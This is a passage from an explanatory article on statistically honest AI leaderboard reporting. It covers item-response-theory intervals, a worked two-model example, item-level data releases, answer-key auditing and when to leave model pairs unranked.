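| Whether the intervals include uncertainty about the items | Intervals that treat estimated difficulties as exact are too narrow, especially for models that took different items. |
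| Observed and predicted cells, marked apart | A prediction adds assumptions but no new response from the model. |
| Results under other assumptions about missing data | Readers can see how much selective reporting it would take to change the order. |
| Pairs left unranked, and any adjustment for multiple comparisons | A single numbered list implies that the evaluator has settled every comparison. |

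Evaluators can publish the overlaps for all pairs in a data file and print only those for neighbouring models. They should also record the exact model version, scaffold and settings for each row.

Reports increasingly need to label which scores come from human votes and which are predictions. In July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on past votes. A reward model predicts which answers people will prefer. Arena presents these scores as immediate ratings for use while human votes accumulate, and they can be useful for that.

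### A report for models A and B

In the running example, A answered mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones. A leaderboard that published only averages would show this:

| Rank | Model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 64% |
| 2 | B | 47% |

To complete the example, suppose the benchmark has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. Before running either model, the evaluator gave half of the items to A and the other half to B. A fuller report would look like this:

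| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items answered | 80 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 80 hard |
| Coverage | 50% | 50% |
| Information | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| Estimated position | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted score on all 200 items | 50% | 60% |
| Possible ranks | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The notes below it would read:

- **Result:** The order of A and B is unresolved. B's estimated lead is 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 1.22.
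- **Link:** A and B share no items. Other models supplied 226 responses that link the easy items to the hard ones.
- **Scale:** A 1 means a correct answer. The easy items are fixed at −1, and every discrimination is 1.
- **Uncertainty:** The interval includes uncertainty about the difficulty gap between easy and hard items. It needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because the report compares only two models.
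- **Missing results:** The evaluator assigned the items in advance and recorded every response. The fit uses no predicted cells.
- **Sensitivity:** The models would tie if the hard items were 1.2 units harder than the easy ones, instead of the estimated 2. They would also tie if B's results omitted 39% of its failures and A's were complete.

If A and B were two of 20 models in a full ranking, a Bonferroni adjustment would widen the interval to between −0.85 and 1.85.

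If we assume nothing about the missing answers, A's score on the full benchmark could be from 32% to 82%, and B's from about 24% to 74%.

### Release results for each item

Outsiders can't check most of a report like this if it gives only averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Every evaluation already produces these data, but researchers often discard them after calculating the average. If the data were published, other analysts could refit the scale, find faulty items and look for signs of leaked questions.

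The position paper introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Its format stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received and records the model's settings. OpenEval's response table is incomplete. If every response came from a different model–item pair, the responses would cover about 15% of the possible pairs. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

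Wrong answer keys can affect rankings because they penalise strong models for correct answers. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used responses from 114 models to look for items with wrong keys. For each item, they compared how well two curves fit the responses, one on which the strongest models always agree with the key and one on which they never do. If the second fits better, the key is suspect. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled according to reference labels produced with the help of GPT-5.4. Those labels aren't certain, but the method gives people a short list of items to check.

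Land and Bikel also found a reward model that agreed with the suspected wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developer may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Either problem would raise the model's average score and be mistaken for ability.

The main objection to releasing these data is that developers could train on published items and answers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first releasing a table of scores with item numbers and subjects, then publishing each item's text when they retire it. With the table alone, other researchers can check links, fit an item response model, and use Land and Bikel's method to flag suspicious answer keys, although someone with access to the text has to inspect the flagged keys. Some risk remains, because a developer that sees which of its own model's answers were marked correct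 learns part of the answer key.

Releasing more of Arena's votes and prompts would reduce the advantage of developers whose models appear most often, but it would also help everyone tune models to Arena's users. LMArena's policy is to share only part of its data, after removing personal information. Tests of dangerous requests may need stricter limits, such as publishing scores without the responses.

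Another objection is the storage and work involved. The scores themselves take little space. At one byte each, LiveCodeBench's 75,960 cells would fit in less than 80 kilobytes. Full transcripts take much more, particularly for agents, and converting results from different test programs takes work. The position paper acknowledges that maintaining a unified collection is too much for any single research group, and proposes a shared format with tools to convert and validate data. Every Eval Ever, another shared collection, accepts results for individual items as well as whole benchmarks, according to Land and Bikel. Evaluators can therefore contribute averages when they can't release more, but averages alone aren't enough for the item checks.

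### When to leave models unranked

An evaluator should decline to rank two models when the data leave their order open. The remedy depends on the cause:

| Why the order is unsettled | What to run next |
|---|---|
| The adjusted interval for the difference includes zero | More items near both models' positions, preferably the same items for both |
| No two-way link connects the models | Anchor items or bridging models that produce both successes and failures |
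| The order depends on which subjects each model took | Items from the subjects that each model lacks |
| The order depends on why results are missing | A random sample of the empty cells |

Running more items is worthwhile if the difference matters and the cost is reasonable. Z's lead of 0.6 over Y would pass the adjusted test with about 27% more information on both models. Y's lead of 0.3 over X would need about five times the current information. These figures assume the gaps stay the same, which they may not. A gap of 0.3 changes the chance of success on an item by at most 7.5 percentage points, so the evaluator may reasonably leave the order of Y and X unresolved.

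Balkır and colleagues suggest reporting two models as tied if their order is still unclear when the budget runs out. "Unresolved" is a better label for most such pairs, because readers may take a tie to mean that the models are equally good, when B could be more than a unit ahead of A. Before calling two models practically equal, the evaluator should set a limit below which a difference is negligible, such as 0.2 units, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

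An unresolved comparison can still help someone who has to choose between A and B now. The roughly 91% chance that B is ahead may be enough to choose B if the two cost the same and a mistake would be easy to reverse. If the scale measured how readily models refuse dangerous requests and a wrong choice could cause serious harm, it would be better to run more items first.
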